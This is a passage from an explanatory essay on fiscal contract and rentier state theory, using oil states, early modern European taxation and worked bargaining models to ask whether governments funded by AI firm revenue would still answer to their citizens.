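# Taxes, oil money and AI revenue: does a government that does not need its citizens' taxes still answer to them?

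## What governments live on and why it may matter

Governments get their money mainly by taxing people and businesses or by collecting income from something the state controls, such as an oilfield, a canal or a shareholding. According to fiscal contract theory, rulers who needed taxes had to win over the people who could withhold them, and did so by giving them a say over policy. Rentier state theory is the related view that rulers with plenty of other income, above all from oil, can concede less to their citizens because they need less from them.

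The political economist Moore argues in *Between Coercion and Contract* that government tends to be better where it depends on broad taxation. Moore is more cautious in *Revenues, State Formation, and the Quality of Governance in Developing Countries*, which finds the link between revenue and the shape of the state convincing for western European history but warns against firm conclusions about poorer countries today, because their circumstances are very different.

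This old argument can now be applied to artificial intelligence. Rich democracies get most of their revenue from taxes on wages and on what wage earners buy. If AI did much of the work and AI firms supplied much of the revenue, would governments still have reason to answer to citizens? No government yet gets most of its revenue from taxing AI firms, owning shares in them or running them, so the evidence has to come from governments that rely on other sources of revenue.

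### Where public money comes from

| Source | Who pays | What keeps the money coming |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on work, such as income tax on wages and social security contributions | Workers and employers | People have jobs and declare their pay |
| Taxes on consumption, such as value added tax and fuel duty | Shoppers, by way of sellers | Households have money to spend |
| Taxes on profits | Companies | Firms make profits and report them in the country |
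| Royalties | Companies that extract a resource belonging to the state | The resource lasts and its price holds up |
| Dividends | Companies and funds in which the state has a stake | The businesses or investments do well |
| Aid | Foreign governments and international agencies | The donors still see a reason to give |

Non-tax revenue is government income from sources other than taxes, such as royalties, dividends, aid, fees, fines and canal tolls. In countries without much oil or mineral wealth, it is typically about a tenth of total government revenue.

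The United States is fairly typical of rich democracies in relying on taxes on people's earnings. In fiscal year 2024, its federal government got roughly half of its revenue from individual income tax, about a third from payroll taxes and about a tenth from tax on company profits. States and cities have their own revenue, much of it from sales and property taxes. Saudi Arabia, a monarchy, got about 60 per cent of its state revenue from oil in 2024. Most of the rest came from taxes, chiefly on goods and services, and the country has no income tax on wages.

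That is already a less extreme case than the founders of rentier state theory studied. In *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, the Egyptian economist Beblawi (1987) put oil at more than 90 per cent of budget revenue in the Arab oil states of the time. The Carnegie Endowment (2008) gave a similar figure for Kuwait.

The theory depends on how many people have to work, earn and cooperate before a government gets its money, which the accounting distinction between tax and non-tax revenue does not quite capture. A government can take its oil money as a royalty, a special tax on oil company profits or a dividend from a national oil company, but only the profits tax is recorded as tax revenue. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) accordingly counts export taxes and corporate taxes, along with state-owned enterprises, among the ways states capture mineral wealth. Corporation tax from three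 very large AI firms would be tax revenue by any accounting standard, but it would come from only three taxpayers.

### Rent

Economists use "rent" to mean income from owning something scarce, beyond what it takes to keep that thing in use. This is broader than the everyday sense of what a tenant pays a landlord. The idea goes back to the classical economists, and David Ricardo's treatment of mines fits oil best.

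Mañé-Estrada and Albinyana (2023), in *Revisiting Rentierism through the Lens of Algerian Gas*, explain rent by comparing Iraqi oil, which is cheap to extract, with North Sea oil, which is not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a North Sea barrel costs $50 to produce, including a normal return for the investor, and an Iraqi barrel costs $10. If the world wants more oil than the cheap fields can supply, it also needs North Sea oil, and the price cannot stay below $50 for long or the North Sea producers would stop. Buyers in a single world market pay the same price for both barrels, so the owner of the Iraqi field receives $40 more than it takes to keep the field running. This $40 is rent, which the owner receives for having a better field and not for any extra effort.

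Oil rent arises only if somebody owns the fields, the fields differ in quality, oil sells at a common price, and it is scarce enough to bring the poorer fields into use. Mañé-Estrada and Albinyana stress that the last two conditions did not arise naturally. In their account, the world oil market became unified only in the 1970s, and because oil tends towards oversupply, the exporters' cartel OPEC has had to maintain the scarcity. On this view, rent depends as much on political arrangements between countries as on geology, and it can shrink when those arrangements change.

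Rent is an unusually convenient source of income for a government. Adam Smith observed that high wages and profits cause high prices, whereas high rent is the effect of a high price. A state that raises wage taxes steeply may find that people work less or hide their earnings, but a state that takes most of the $40 in the example leaves the field worth operating. Rent is hard to measure, however. Beblawi cites the economist Alfred Marshall's view that pure rent hardly ever occurs, since nearly all income contains some return on past effort or investment. An oil company's profit is part rent and part reward for finding the oil, and an AI firm's profit would be just as hard to divide.

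### The rentier state

A rentier state gets its income largely from rents that its population's work does not produce, such as oil revenue, rather than from taxing its citizens. Early twentieth-century economists, including Lenin, used the term for European powers that lent money abroad and collected the interest. The Iranian economist Hossein Mahdavy gave it its present meaning in a 1970 essay on Iran, which defined rentier states by the payments they receive from foreign individuals, companies or governments.

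Mahdavy was mostly interested in how oil money affected Iran's industry. According to Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, the political argument came only in a short passage at the end. Mahdavy observed that a government that can grow and fund itself without taxing its citizens is independent of them, and has more money to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Most of the later literature grew out of that remark, after the oil price rises of the 1970s and the nationalisation of oilfields across the Middle East had given governments far more money.

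Beblawi turned the idea into a working definition with four conditions. First, rent must predominate, since every economy contains some. Second, the rent must come from abroad. Domestic landlords need their tenants to produce something, and their rent merely moves income from one group to another, whereas foreign rent can sustain a country that produces little else. Third, only a few people help generate the rent. In the Arab oil states of the 1980s, by Beblawi's figures, 2 to 3 per cent of the labour force produced and distributed the oil wealth, which made up 60 to 80 per cent of measured GDP. Fourth, the government is the main recipient of the rent, so it distributes the country's income.

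These conditions exclude a country that lives on foreign tourists, because much of its population has to work to serve them. An AI firm that sold mainly to businesses in its own country would not meet the requirement that the rent come from abroad, though it might easily meet the others. The rent does not have to come from oil. Beblawi also counted foreign aid, pipeline fees and Suez Canal tolls as external rent, and called Egypt a semi-rentier state because of them. Money sent home by Egyptians working abroad was harder to classify, because the workers had earned it but for the country it resembled aid. Ross points out that the strict definition excludes such remittances anyway, because they go to families and not to the treasury.

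In a chapter of *The Rentier State* (1987), which he edited with Beblawi, the political scientist Giacomo Luciani divides states by what they do, into production states and allocation states. A production state taxes its own economy, so its income depends on how well its people do, which gives it a direct interest in their prosperity. An allocation state receives its income from abroad and hands it out. Growth at home does not add to its budget, so "all it needs is an expenditure policy", as Luciani writes in a line quoted in Gray's *Towards a Theory of 'Late Rentierism' in the Arab States*.

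Luciani's test, as scholars usually cite it, defines an allocation state as one that gets more than 40 per cent of its revenue from oil or other foreign sources and whose spending is a substantial share of GDP. Saudi Arabia still exceeds the revenue threshold, while the United States is far below it.

Other writers have used different thresholds, and some have used different measures. Okruhlik (1999), in *Rentier Wealth, Unruly Law, and the Rise of Opposition*, notes that researchers variously measure rent against GDP, the government budget, revenues from abroad or foreign exchange earnings. The economist Robert Barro classed a country as an oil state only if net oil exports made up at least two-thirds of all its exports and about 1 per cent of the world's. Ross preferred a continuous measure, the value of fuel exports divided by GDP, which for the mid-1990s gave about 46 per cent for Kuwait,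 34 per cent for Saudi Arabia and 13 per cent for Norway. He objected that cut-offs imply oil has little or no influence until a country crosses them. This seems right, since the 40 per cent figure is useful for deciding which countries to call rentier states, but nothing in the theory suggests that politics changes once a country passes it.

Another reason to use the label "rentier state" with some care is that it describes a government's income without showing whether that income shaped its politics. Beblawi wrote that he chose the term, for lack of a better one, to describe the prominence of oil in the Arab economies. Luciani said in 2020 that he had never meant it as the only tool, or even the main one, for understanding oil producers. Mañé-Estrada and Albinyana complain that later writers turned this description into a cause and used it to explain slow growth, civil war and the absence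 of democracy.

### Parliaments, democracy, accountability and spending

Answering to citizens can mean several things, and different kinds of research cover different meanings. Histories of European parliaments are mainly about representation, meaning that people who speak for some part of the population have a recognised role in decisions on taxes, laws or spending. Cross-country statistical studies are mostly about democracy, and studies of towns with sudden oil income are more often about corruption and public services. A finding about one of these does not necessarily hold for the others.

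A country can have a parliament without being a democracy, because voters may still be unable to choose or remove those who govern. In 2008, when petroleum supplied over 90 per cent of government income, Kuwait had what the Carnegie Endowment described as lively parliamentary elections, and the elected members caused ministers real trouble. But voters could not replace the ruling family, and in 2024 the emir suspended the parliament. Saudi Arabia's assembly, a consultative council, is not elected at all. Three successive kings proposed it, each time after a crisis, and its building was ready in 1986, but King Fahd did not appoint its members until 1993, according to Okruhlik.

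Even claims that are plainly about democracy differ. Researchers use the term "political resource curse" for the claim that oil or mineral income makes government less democratic or less accountable. Smith and Waldner show that some mean that oil makes countries less democratic, others that it helps existing autocracies last, and others that it stabilises whatever regime is in place. If oil stabilises regimes in general, it should also help democracies survive, and Smith and Waldner note that oil revenue arguably financed decades of democracy in Venezuela.

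Accountability is the ability of citizens to find out what rulers do and to reward or punish them for it. Elections are one way to punish rulers, but they are of limited use to voters who cannot see the government's accounts. People without elections may still ask to see those accounts. In July 1992, Saudi religious figures petitioned the government to disclose state spending publicly and to provide a way to bring officials to court over violations of civil rights. The demands Okruhlik lists also include making religious law the sole basis of legislation, but they do not include elections.

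Accountability also differs from responsiveness. Gray argues, plausibly, that the Gulf monarchies have to respond to what their societies want, because no regime can repress or buy off everybody, and that they do so without being democratic. But a ruler who raises salaries because he fears unrest is acting on his own estimate of what people will tolerate, and he can revise it without asking them.

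Spending well on citizens is also different from answering to them. Ross separates the claim that oil makes states less democratic from the claim that it makes them worse at promoting development, and notes that writers often conflate the two. Beblawi, a critic of the system, judged the health care, schooling and infrastructure of the Arab oil states to be usually adequate and sometimes excellent, at little or no cost to the user. The same governments bought land from favoured families at prices almost unrelated to its market value. Citizens could benefit from such a state without having any say in who got what. Similarly, a government could pay every household a good income out of AI revenue, and no one could tell from the payments alone whether those households could do anything if the government decided to stop.

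## How a need for taxes could force rulers to bargain

People without a vote or public office may still be able to withhold money that their ruler needs. The ruler can try to take it by force or do without it, but both can be difficult, and according to fiscal contract theory, European rulers often found it easier to bargain.

### War and resistance

The best-known account of why rulers needed so much money, *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* by the sociologist Tilly (1985), compares European governments of the past few centuries to protection rackets. A racketeer creates a danger and then charges people for reducing it. Tilly argued that rulers often did the same, because many of the threats their subjects faced came from the rulers' own wars and tax collectors. He thought this comparison was more accurate than the idea of a social contract. The word "contract" in the name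 of the theory is therefore a little misleading, because in this account people pay when someone with an army demands it, and they get something back only if they can make the demand hard to enforce.

A lord fighting rivals for control of a territory needs soldiers, weapons and food. He can pay for these for a while by conquest, by selling his own property or by seizing other people's, but in the long run he needs regular taxes and loans. Collecting taxes requires officials, accounts and courts, which outlast the war. It also provokes resistance. Where ordinary people resisted vigorously, Tilly argued, the authorities conceded "guarantees of rights, representative institutions, courts of appeal", which limited what rulers could do afterwards.

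Until the sixteenth century the English expected their kings to live off royal property and to levy taxes only for war. Wars pushed taxes up, and taxes seldom fell back to their old level when peace came. During the wars against Napoleon, British taxes rose from 15 to 24 per cent of national income. The French crown borrowed heavily. Its debt grew from 300 million francs in 1595 to about 3 billion by 1715, or some eighteen years of royal revenue.

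Rulers used force freely, but no monarch with more than a small city-state could govern with soldiers alone, or pay enough officials to reach every household. Kings depended on landlords and other local notables to govern for them, who could also lead a revolt. Tilly thought that the English Revolution of 1640 affected political institutions far more than any Tudor rebellion partly because the gentry mobilised against Charles I.

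Rulers in different places had to deal with different people. Tilly's essay notes that taxes on land were expensive to collect, whereas taxes on trade were cheap to collect if the goods had to pass a checkpoint, as ships entering the Baltic had to pass Denmark. His later book, *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), builds this into a theory of several paths. On the coercion-intensive path, which Russia and Brandenburg-Prussia followed, there were few towns and little money to tax. Rulers took recruits, food and labour from peasants, relied on landlords to enforce this, and in exchange left the landlords with great power over the peasants. These rulers ended up with large bureaucracies. On the capital-intensive path, which Venice and the Dutch Republic followed, governments used merchants' money to buy ships and hire soldiers. They needed far fewer officials but had to govern in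 the merchants' interest, and merchants often ran the government themselves. England and France combined the two methods.

Rulers bargained in both Holland and Prussia, but in Prussia they bargained with landlords, and peasants bore the burden. Karaman and Pamuk (2013) found that authoritarian governments in more urban economies, and representative governments in more rural ones, tended to underperform in war. If that is right, military pressure tended to favour parliaments in more urban economies and autocrats in more rural ones.

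Tilly wrote that his 1985 essay offered "no evidence worthy of the name", so it is best read as a proposed mechanism. He also says little about when a ruler will respond to resistance by calling a parliament, and when by using more soldiers or cutting taxes.

### What limits a ruler who wants revenue

The political scientist Margaret Levi gives a fuller account of that choice in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988). She assumes that rulers take as much revenue as they can, and she calls this predatory rule even if they want the money for something generous, such as building hospitals.

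How much rulers can take depends partly on their bargaining power, which is greater when they, rather than other people, control the money, soldiers and political support they need. It also depends on transaction costs, the costs of agreeing on a tax, finding out what people own, checking that they pay and punishing those who do not. A king who cannot afford enough officials may sell the right to collect a tax to private businessmen, who pay him a fixed sum and keep whatever they collect. He gets less than his subjects pay, but he saves the cost of collection. A third factor is how much a ruler values future revenue compared with revenue now, which economists call his discount rate. A king who expects to lose his throne soon has little reason to leave his subjects enough to invest.

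Levi applied this scheme to several cases, including medieval England and France. She concluded that English monarchs were weaker relative to their constituents than French monarchs, and so made concessions that the French could avoid. On this view, a ruler's weakness is good for representation. Boucoyannis (2015), who quotes Levi's conclusion in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation*, a critique of bargaining theories, argues nearly the opposite.

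Levi's other main idea is quasi-voluntary compliance. In a well-run state, most taxpayers choose to pay without an official forcing them, though the state punishes people it catches not paying. Levi argues that they continue to choose to pay if the ruler keeps his promises and other people pay too. Punishment matters mainly because it reassures willing taxpayers that others will also pay. For example, a merchant who is willing to pay his share of the cost of a fleet wants to know that his competitors will not get its protection for nothing.

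Such compliance costs the ruler little to enforce. Levi, Tyler and Saks (2012) similarly argue that legitimacy, the belief that people have an obligation to obey their government, allows a government to spend less on coercion and monitoring. They also warn that legitimacy implies only that people acquiesce, and that governments have often used it to win support for morally dubious laws. Good conduct does not guarantee legitimacy either, since Levi (2019) calls a government's trustworthiness at best a necessary condition for people to regard it as legitimate. A high rate of willing payment is therefore rather weak evidence that a government answers to its taxpayers, who may be paying out of habit or patriotism.

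### Why owners of mobile assets get better terms

Some taxpayers can bargain better than others. In *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, Bates and Lien (1985) argue that a government seeking revenue may defer to taxpayers' policy preferences so that they pay more willingly, and that taxpayers with more mobile assets may gain more from this. An asset is mobile if its owner can hide it, move it abroad or stop producing it when a ruler taxes it. A merchant's silver, which can be sent to another port, is more mobile than a landowner's field.

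Bates and Lien used standard economic methods to model the rise of parliaments in western Europe. The notation below is a simple illustration of the reasoning and is not theirs.

1. The ruler chooses a tax rate tᵢ for each group of owners i, and a policy p, such as how much of the fleet guards trade routes.
2. The owners decide how much of their wealth to leave where the ruler can tax it. This tax base, Bᵢ(tᵢ, p), depends on both the tax rate and the policy.
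3. The ruler collects R = Σ tᵢBᵢ(tᵢ, p). Knowing how owners will react, he picks the rates and the policy that make R as large as possible.

For a group that can move its wealth, the best tax rate satisfies

Bᵢ + tᵢ(∂Bᵢ/∂tᵢ) = 0.

The first term is the gain from taxing the remaining wealth slightly more, and the second is the loss from wealth that leaves. The ruler raises the rate until the loss cancels the gain. If a group cannot move any of its wealth, the second term is zero and revenue keeps rising with the rate, so he takes as much as its members can bear.

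The best policy satisfies

Σ tᵢ(∂Bᵢ/∂p) = 0.

Each group's weight in the ruler's decision is the amount of taxable wealth it would add or withdraw if the policy changed, multiplied by the tax rate it pays. If merchants would bring more ships into port under a different foreign policy, the ruler has a financial reason to adopt it. If the landowners' wealth stays the same whatever he does, their weight is zero. The formula does not include the number of people in each group.

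Economists have long recommended a similar distribution of taxes for a different reason. Frank Ramsey worked out how to raise a given sum while distorting what people buy and produce as little as possible. In the simplest case, as *In Praise of Frank Ramsey* explains, the tax as a share of the price should equal one divided by the elasticity of demand plus one divided by the elasticity of supply. Elasticity measures how strongly people react to a change in price. If the supply of a good cannot react at all, that good should bear the whole tax. Such a tax falls on the people least able to escape it, who by Bates and Lien's reasoning also have the least influence over how the government spends the money.

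However, greater mobility does not always give merchants more influence. If they can hide nearly all their wealth, the ruler collects little from them, and he may stop trying to please them unless a concession would let him tax much of it. Mobility also depends on having alternatives. A merchant whose ships have to pass Denmark cannot pressure the Danish king by threatening to use another route.

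A say over policy can make people readier to pay taxes because they can expect more for their money. Tilly borrowed an example from the economic historian Frederic Lane. A prince collects 75 in taxes, spends 50 on holding off enemies and keeping his subjects in line, and keeps the remaining 25 as tribute. One of his merchants pays 10 for safe access to world markets, while foreign competitors pay their own princes 15 for the same access. The merchant is 5 better off than they are, and has that much reason to stay. Lane expected a self-interested monarch to maximise the tribute and not to care about the merchant's 5, but a government that citizens effectively owned would keep the tribute low and try to increase the merchant's advantage. Merchants who have a say can push policy in that direction.

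### A worked example

Suppose a ruler at war needs 20 million more than he already gets from land. Landowners cannot move their wealth, but he already takes all they can pay, so he has to raise the money from traders, who can move theirs. At a tax rate of t, the traders leave 100(1 − 2t) million of taxable wealth within his reach. That is 80 million at a rate of 10 per cent and 50 million at 25 per cent.

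His revenue from them is 100t(1 − 2t). It peaks at 12.5, when the rate is 25 per cent, so no tax rate gives him 20. If he raises the rate to 40 per cent, he gets only 8, because most of the wealth has gone. A rate below 25 per cent would please the traders but also bring in less than 12.5.

The ruler could instead offer the traders a council that decides where the fleet sails and checks the war accounts. Suppose the traders then leave 100(1 − t) where he can tax it at rate t, because they expect to get more for their taxes. Revenue is now 100t(1 − t), which peaks at 25.

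| | Traders have no say | Traders have a say |
|---|---|---|
| Taxable wealth at rate t | 100(1 − 2t) | 100(1 − t) |
| Most that the ruler can raise | 12.5, at a rate of 25% | 25, at a rate of 50% |
| Rate that raises 12 | 20% | about 14% |
| Rate that raises 20 | None | About 28% |

The ruler must concede if he has no other source of money and will not give up the war. The traders end up paying 20, up from at most 12.5. In Europe, too, consent led to higher taxes per person, which Boucoyannis regards as a paradox for the conventional story, since it presents bargaining as a restraint on rulers. In the example, a higher tax is to be expected, because the ruler sets up the council only to raise more money. The traders accept it because they prefer a higher tax that they have some control over to a lower one that they do not.

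Whether a ruler makes this concession depends on how much revenue he needs. A ruler who needed only 12 could tax the traders at 20 per cent and ignore their opinions, so taxation alone does not give them a voice. A ruler who needed 20 but received 7.5 from another source would not have to set up a council either, which is the starting point of rentier state theory.

He might also be able to offer less. If some weaker arrangement, such as a right to be consulted, led the traders to leave 100(1 − 1.25t) within reach, revenue would peak at exactly 20, at a rate of 40 per cent. The traders would much rather have the full council and a rate of 28 per cent. On these figures, the ruler has to give them something, but where they end up between these two arrangements depends on how well each side bargains.

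The landowners get nothing from the ruler. They cannot move their land, so promising them something would not raise any extra money.

### Who gets a voice

In the example, paying taxes is not enough to give people a voice, although the slogan "no taxation without representation" suggests that it is. The landowners pay all they can and have no voice, while the traders, who may be a small minority, have one because they can withhold money. According to Bates and Lien, a government's need for revenue can give "specific fractions of the private sector" control over public policy, and they present the model as an account of democracy's limitations as well as its origins. In Venice and Holland, according to Tilly, oligarchies drawn from the classes that the state protected came to dominate political life. Boucoyannis also points out that in the European countries that matter most to the theory,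 representative institutions existed for centuries before everyone could vote.

The theory may not fit today's wage earners well. In most rich countries employers deduct income tax before paying wages, so employees who disapprove of the government cannot simply withhold the money. They can still work fewer hours, take cash jobs, emigrate or strike, and a government that depends on wage taxes has reason to keep them healthy and employed. But this gives workers less leverage than a merchant with ships, and most of their influence probably comes from voting and organising.

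If so, workers would lose less leverage when AI revenue replaced wage taxes than a simple reading of the theory implies. The change would still affect who could withhold money from the government. If most revenue came from three AI firms that could move their profits abroad, then under the model the government would have a strong financial reason to defer to those firms and none to defer to anyone else.

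### Whether taxpayers can act together

The traders in the example act as one person. If there were a thousand traders with equal wealth, each could withhold at most about a thousandth of 12.5, and no ruler would give up power for that.

Exit avoids part of this difficulty. A trader who moves silver abroad saves tax whether or not anyone else does the same, so the tax base can shrink without anybody organising a protest. Bates and Lien describe this as using the market to defect from the state. But exit does not give the ruler anyone to negotiate with. Somebody has to demand a council, sit on it and defend it if the ruler changes his mind, and traders who leave this work to others still benefit. The threat of exit alone may therefore make a ruler responsive, in that he guesses what traders want and provides it, but not accountable, because they gain no right to decide.

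A ruler may want an assembly for his own reasons. It lowers what Levi calls transaction costs, because he can reach one agreement with representatives instead of haggling with every town, and each town will pay more readily if it knows that the others have agreed. Boucoyannis objects that this assumes what most needs explaining, which is why people at home would pay just because their representative consented in the capital. They have a strong incentive to leave the burden to others. An assembly can make binding decisions only if the state can already enforce them, and Boucoyannis argues that English kings had this power before they had a parliament.

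*No Taxation without Administration* observes that peasants and the urban poor carried out the vast majority of violent resistance to taxes, but elites stayed rich while princes went broke. This fits the idea that quietly withholding taxes works better than revolt. It also suggests that elites often didn't need a formal bargain.

### Whether the ruler can coerce or buy people off

A ruler who can stop wealth from leaving does not need to bargain with its owners. Suppose the ruler in the example hires inspectors instead of setting up a council, and they keep the traders' wealth within reach just as effectively. He can then raise up to 25, and he still has his 20 as long as the inspectors cost no more than 5. The theory therefore depends on coercion being expensive. Coercion plausibly was expensive for early modern kings with few officials, but it may not be for a state with digital records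 of every bank account.

Yet a fiscal contract needs some coercion, because quasi-voluntary compliance depends on punishing people who do not pay. A ruler with a great deal of coercive power does not need to bargain at all, and none of these works gives a figure for how much power that takes.

Rulers could also bargain with powerful people one at a time. Tilly lists tax exemptions, honorary offices and claims on the treasury among the things kings used to win the loyalty of local magnates. A duke with a personal exemption has less reason to want a parliament, and he may well oppose one that would tax him. Boucoyannis argues that where groups were strong enough to bargain hard over taxes, as in France, they resisted the king's demands, and representation never became the way of governing the whole country. In this account, effective parliaments grew up where kings could tax even the nobility,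 who then had a reason to organise and set limits.

The two theories therefore differ on who gains a say in government. Bates and Lien expect it to be owners who can move their wealth elsewhere. Boucoyannis expects it to be powerful people who cannot escape the tax and so have to fight over how the ruler sets it. Both could be right about different periods, and Boucoyannis allows that bargaining may matter more once a parliament exists. Under either theory, people who are both poor and unable to leave would gain little say.

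### Whether promises bind

A king can promise the traders a say, take their money and then ignore them. If they feel cheated, they can go back to hiding their wealth, and in the example his revenue falls from 20 to 12.5 at most, a loss of at least 7.5 in every later year. Suppose that he can gain 10 immediately by breaking his word, perhaps by seizing a fund that the council controls. If he values next year's money at 90 per cent of this year's, and so on for each year after that, the future losses are worth at least

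7.5 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 67.5

to him, and he does better to keep his promise. If he values next year's money at only half of this year's, the same calculation gives 7.5, and he may well take the 10.

A king who is losing a war poses a problem for the theory. He needs money now and cares little about later years, so the pressure that leads him to make a promise to taxpayers also tempts him to break it. Taxpayers can partly protect themselves by granting taxes for only a year or two at a time, or by holding the money until they have approved the spending. Both methods work only if taxpayers can still withhold the next payment.

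Interest rates give some idea of how far people trusted royal promises. *No Taxation without Administration* describes crowns that paid very high interest on their debts, while the estates (assemblies of privileged groups) and urban elites could borrow cheaply in their own names. Some profited by lending the money on to the crown. In 1522, Francis I of France borrowed 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris at 12.5 per cent, through a loan that the city government administered. The crown later defaulted on these bonds. According to Tilly, this helped turn the Parisian bourgeoisie against the monarchy during the Fronde, the French civil wars of the mid-seventeenth century. The risk of losing their support had not been enough to make the crown pay its debts.

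## How revenue without taxation could free rulers from citizens

The ruler who needed 20 million for his war could get at most 12.5 million from the traders unless he gave them a council. Suppose he also receives 10 million a year from oil. He then needs only 10 million from the traders, which he can raise at a tax rate of about 14 per cent without giving them a council. The traders pay half of what they would have paid with a council but have no say.

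If N is what the ruler is determined to spend and O is his oil income, he has to bargain only when

N − O > 12.5.

Oil therefore only has to cover the part of the budget that he cannot raise without consent. With 5 million from oil he would still have to set up the council, and with 10 million he would have to do so only if the cost of the war rose above 22.5 million. A fall in oil income should also bring concessions, unless he can borrow or cut spending. Ross cites Laurie Brand's study of Jordan, where a drop in foreign aid and in money sent home by workers abroad led to greater pressure for political representation in the 1980s.

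This reasoning assumes that the ruler wants a fixed sum. If he wants as much as he can get, as Levi assumes, a council is worth the same to him with or without oil, because it doubles the most he can collect from the traders, from 12.5 million to 25 million. Oil then changes his decision only if an extra million matters less to him once he is rich, or if oil gives him more to lose by sharing power. Both are plausible. He could have more to lose because a council that checked the war accounts would probably want to see the oil accounts too.

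### Five ways oil money could weaken citizens

Taxation is only one of five mechanisms that Ross described in 2001. They have different implications, but all five could operate in the same country, so finding that oil states are less democratic is not enough to identify which is responsible.

A government with enough oil money taxes people lightly or not at all, and people who pay little tax may be less inclined to demand a say in government. If so, two governments that spend the same amount should face different demands depending on how they raise the money, and a new tax should provoke demands even if nobody loses any services. The political scientist John Waterbury doubted that this happens in the Middle East. He argued that harsh taxes there had caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but had not led people to press for democracy. A revolt may still persuade a ruler to cut a tax,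 so Waterbury's objection weakens the claim that taxation makes rulers accountable more than the claim that it makes them responsive.

Governments can also spend oil money on jobs, subsidies and favours to win support. All authoritarian governments spend this way to some extent, but oil allows them to do more. Ross mentions research arguing that the Mexican oil boom of the 1970s helped prop up one-party rule. By this explanation, the source of the money does not matter, so borrowed money should buy just as much support. Support should also fall when a government cuts subsidies, even if it still collects no taxes.

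A third possibility is that oil money prevents independent groups from forming. People usually need organisations to demand political rights, and a rich government can make businesses and associations depend on it. Scholars disagree about whether governments do this on purpose. Ruth First thought Libya had no consistent policy against a local business class, but that the state's own ventures and its links with foreign capital left little room for such a class. Kiren Chaudhry argued that Middle Eastern governments in the 1970s deliberately destroyed independent civic institutions and created others that suited them. In either case, the damage should outlast the money, since organisations take years to rebuild. If oil income collapsed, people might be angry about new taxes or lost subsidies but have no effective way to act together.

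Oil can also pay for repression. Citizens may want democracy as much as people elsewhere do, but face a better-equipped army and police force. In the Republic of Congo, according to John Clark, rising oil revenue in the 1990s allowed the government to build up its armed forces and train a special presidential guard. High military spending is not clear evidence of repression, however, because oil can cause regional conflicts, and the government may be arming itself against rebels rather than peaceful opponents. Military spending also does not guarantee a ruler's safety. Iran's government spent much of its oil wealth on the military before the revolution of 1979 overthrew it. *Oil Wealth and Regime Survival in the Developing World, 1960–1999* (2004) found that oil generally made regimes last longer, but that repression did not explain why.

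According to modernisation theory, economic growth leads to democracy because it changes how people live and work. In Ronald Inglehart's version, education makes people better at organising, while specialised jobs get them used to thinking for themselves and give them skills they can bargain with. Growth based on oil can raise incomes without moving many people into such jobs. It should therefore hold back democracy whatever the government does with the money, and even if private companies keep all the profits. An oil state whose people do skilled work should have better prospects. AI could weaken workers in a similar way if it took over skilled jobs, whether or not the government collected any revenue from AI firms.

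### When oil might protect democracy

Each of these mechanisms favours autocracy. In *Crude Democracy* (2008), the political scientist Dunning accepts that oil can have this effect but argues that it can also protect democracy by giving the rich less reason to fear poor voters.

Dunning's model begins with a democracy in which a poor majority governs and a rich elite might overthrow it. The majority first distributes the oil money and decides how heavily to tax private income, meaning all income except oil money. Taxation here stands for any policy that takes from the rich, including land reform. The elite then decides whether to stage a coup, which has downsides such as the risk of prison or exile if it fails. If the elite takes power, it controls the oil money and can reset the tax rate. Otherwise the majority's decisions stand.

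Oil makes a coup more attractive because there is more to seize. The majority could offer the elite a share of the oil money to keep it loyal. But the elite may have only a short period in which it can organise a coup, and it has no guarantee that the majority will keep paying after that. However, a majority with oil money also has less reason to tax the rich, now or later, so the elite has less to gain by ending democracy.

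A simplified version of the elite's gain from a coup is

G = aR + T(R),

where R is oil income, a is the share of it that the elite would gain by seizing power, and T(R) is what it would otherwise lose to redistribution under democracy. The elite stages a coup if G is greater than the cost. More oil raises the first term and lowers the second.

As an invented example, suppose a coup costs the equivalent of 25 million and the elite could keep half of the oil money, with the rest going to soldiers and supporters. Each million of oil income also cuts the elite's taxes by a million, until those taxes reach zero. Without oil, democracy would take 30 million from the elite in a very unequal country and 5 million in a more equal one.

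| Oil income (millions) | Gain from a coup in the unequal country | Gain from a coup in the more equal country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 5 |
| 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 60 | 30 | 30 |

In the unequal country, the elite would stage a coup without oil, but 20 million of oil income prevents this by cutting their taxes from 30 million to 10 million. With 60 million, taxes cannot fall any further, and the elite would stage a coup to take the oil income. In the more equal country, the elite never had much to fear from voters, so oil mainly increases what they would gain from a coup.

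Dunning expects oil to favour democracy where private wealth is very unequal, and autocracy where it is not. The size of the non-oil economy also matters, because if oil is almost the only source of wealth, the elite has little private income to protect and the struggle is for control of the oil.

The result also depends on how much of the oil money the elite could keep after a coup. If the elite could keep all of it, 20 million of oil income would leave the gain from a coup in the unequal country at 30 million, and democracy would be no safer. In this version, extra oil income protects democracy only if it saves the elite more in taxes than they could seize in oil money.

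Dunning applies similar reasoning to autocracies in the chapter *Resource Rents and the Political Regime*. When ordinary people mobilise, an elite with oil has more reason to repress them or buy them off, because democracy would mean losing control of the oil money. But the elite also has less reason to fear heavy taxes under a democratic government.

Venezuela is Dunning's main example. It remained a democracy in the 1960s and 1970s while coups ended democracy in much of South America, and it became less stable as oil revenue fell in the 1980s and 1990s. Dunning also studies Bolivia, Chile, Ecuador and Botswana, and argues that such countries are democratic partly because of their resources.

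The timing in Venezuela fits this argument, but it would also fit a simpler one in which elected governments used oil money to please voters. Telling them apart would require knowing whether rich Venezuelans faced less redistribution during the booms, and whether this was why they tolerated elections. *Crude Democracy* acknowledges that other social and economic channels, or differences in institutions, could have produced the statistical pattern, so it turns to detailed case studies.

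Dunning's argument would apply to AI revenue only if the money came from something other than the elite's wealth. If the richest people in a country own its AI firms, taxing those firms would redistribute their wealth, which is what they fear.

### Why needing citizens' money may not be enough

The philosopher David Wiens argues in *Natural Resources and Government Responsiveness* (2013) that losing its oil money would make a government answer to its citizens only if they could withhold the money it then needed from them. Rentier state theory seems to imply that losing the oil money would be enough.

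Wiens adapts a scheme by the economist Albert Hirschman, in which people who dislike a change can leave, complain or put up with it. In his version, a government is considering a tax increase on someone who owns an asset. The owner can move his investment elsewhere, object, which leaves him somewhat worse off, or keep investing and pay. If he objects, the government can restore the old rate or ignore him.

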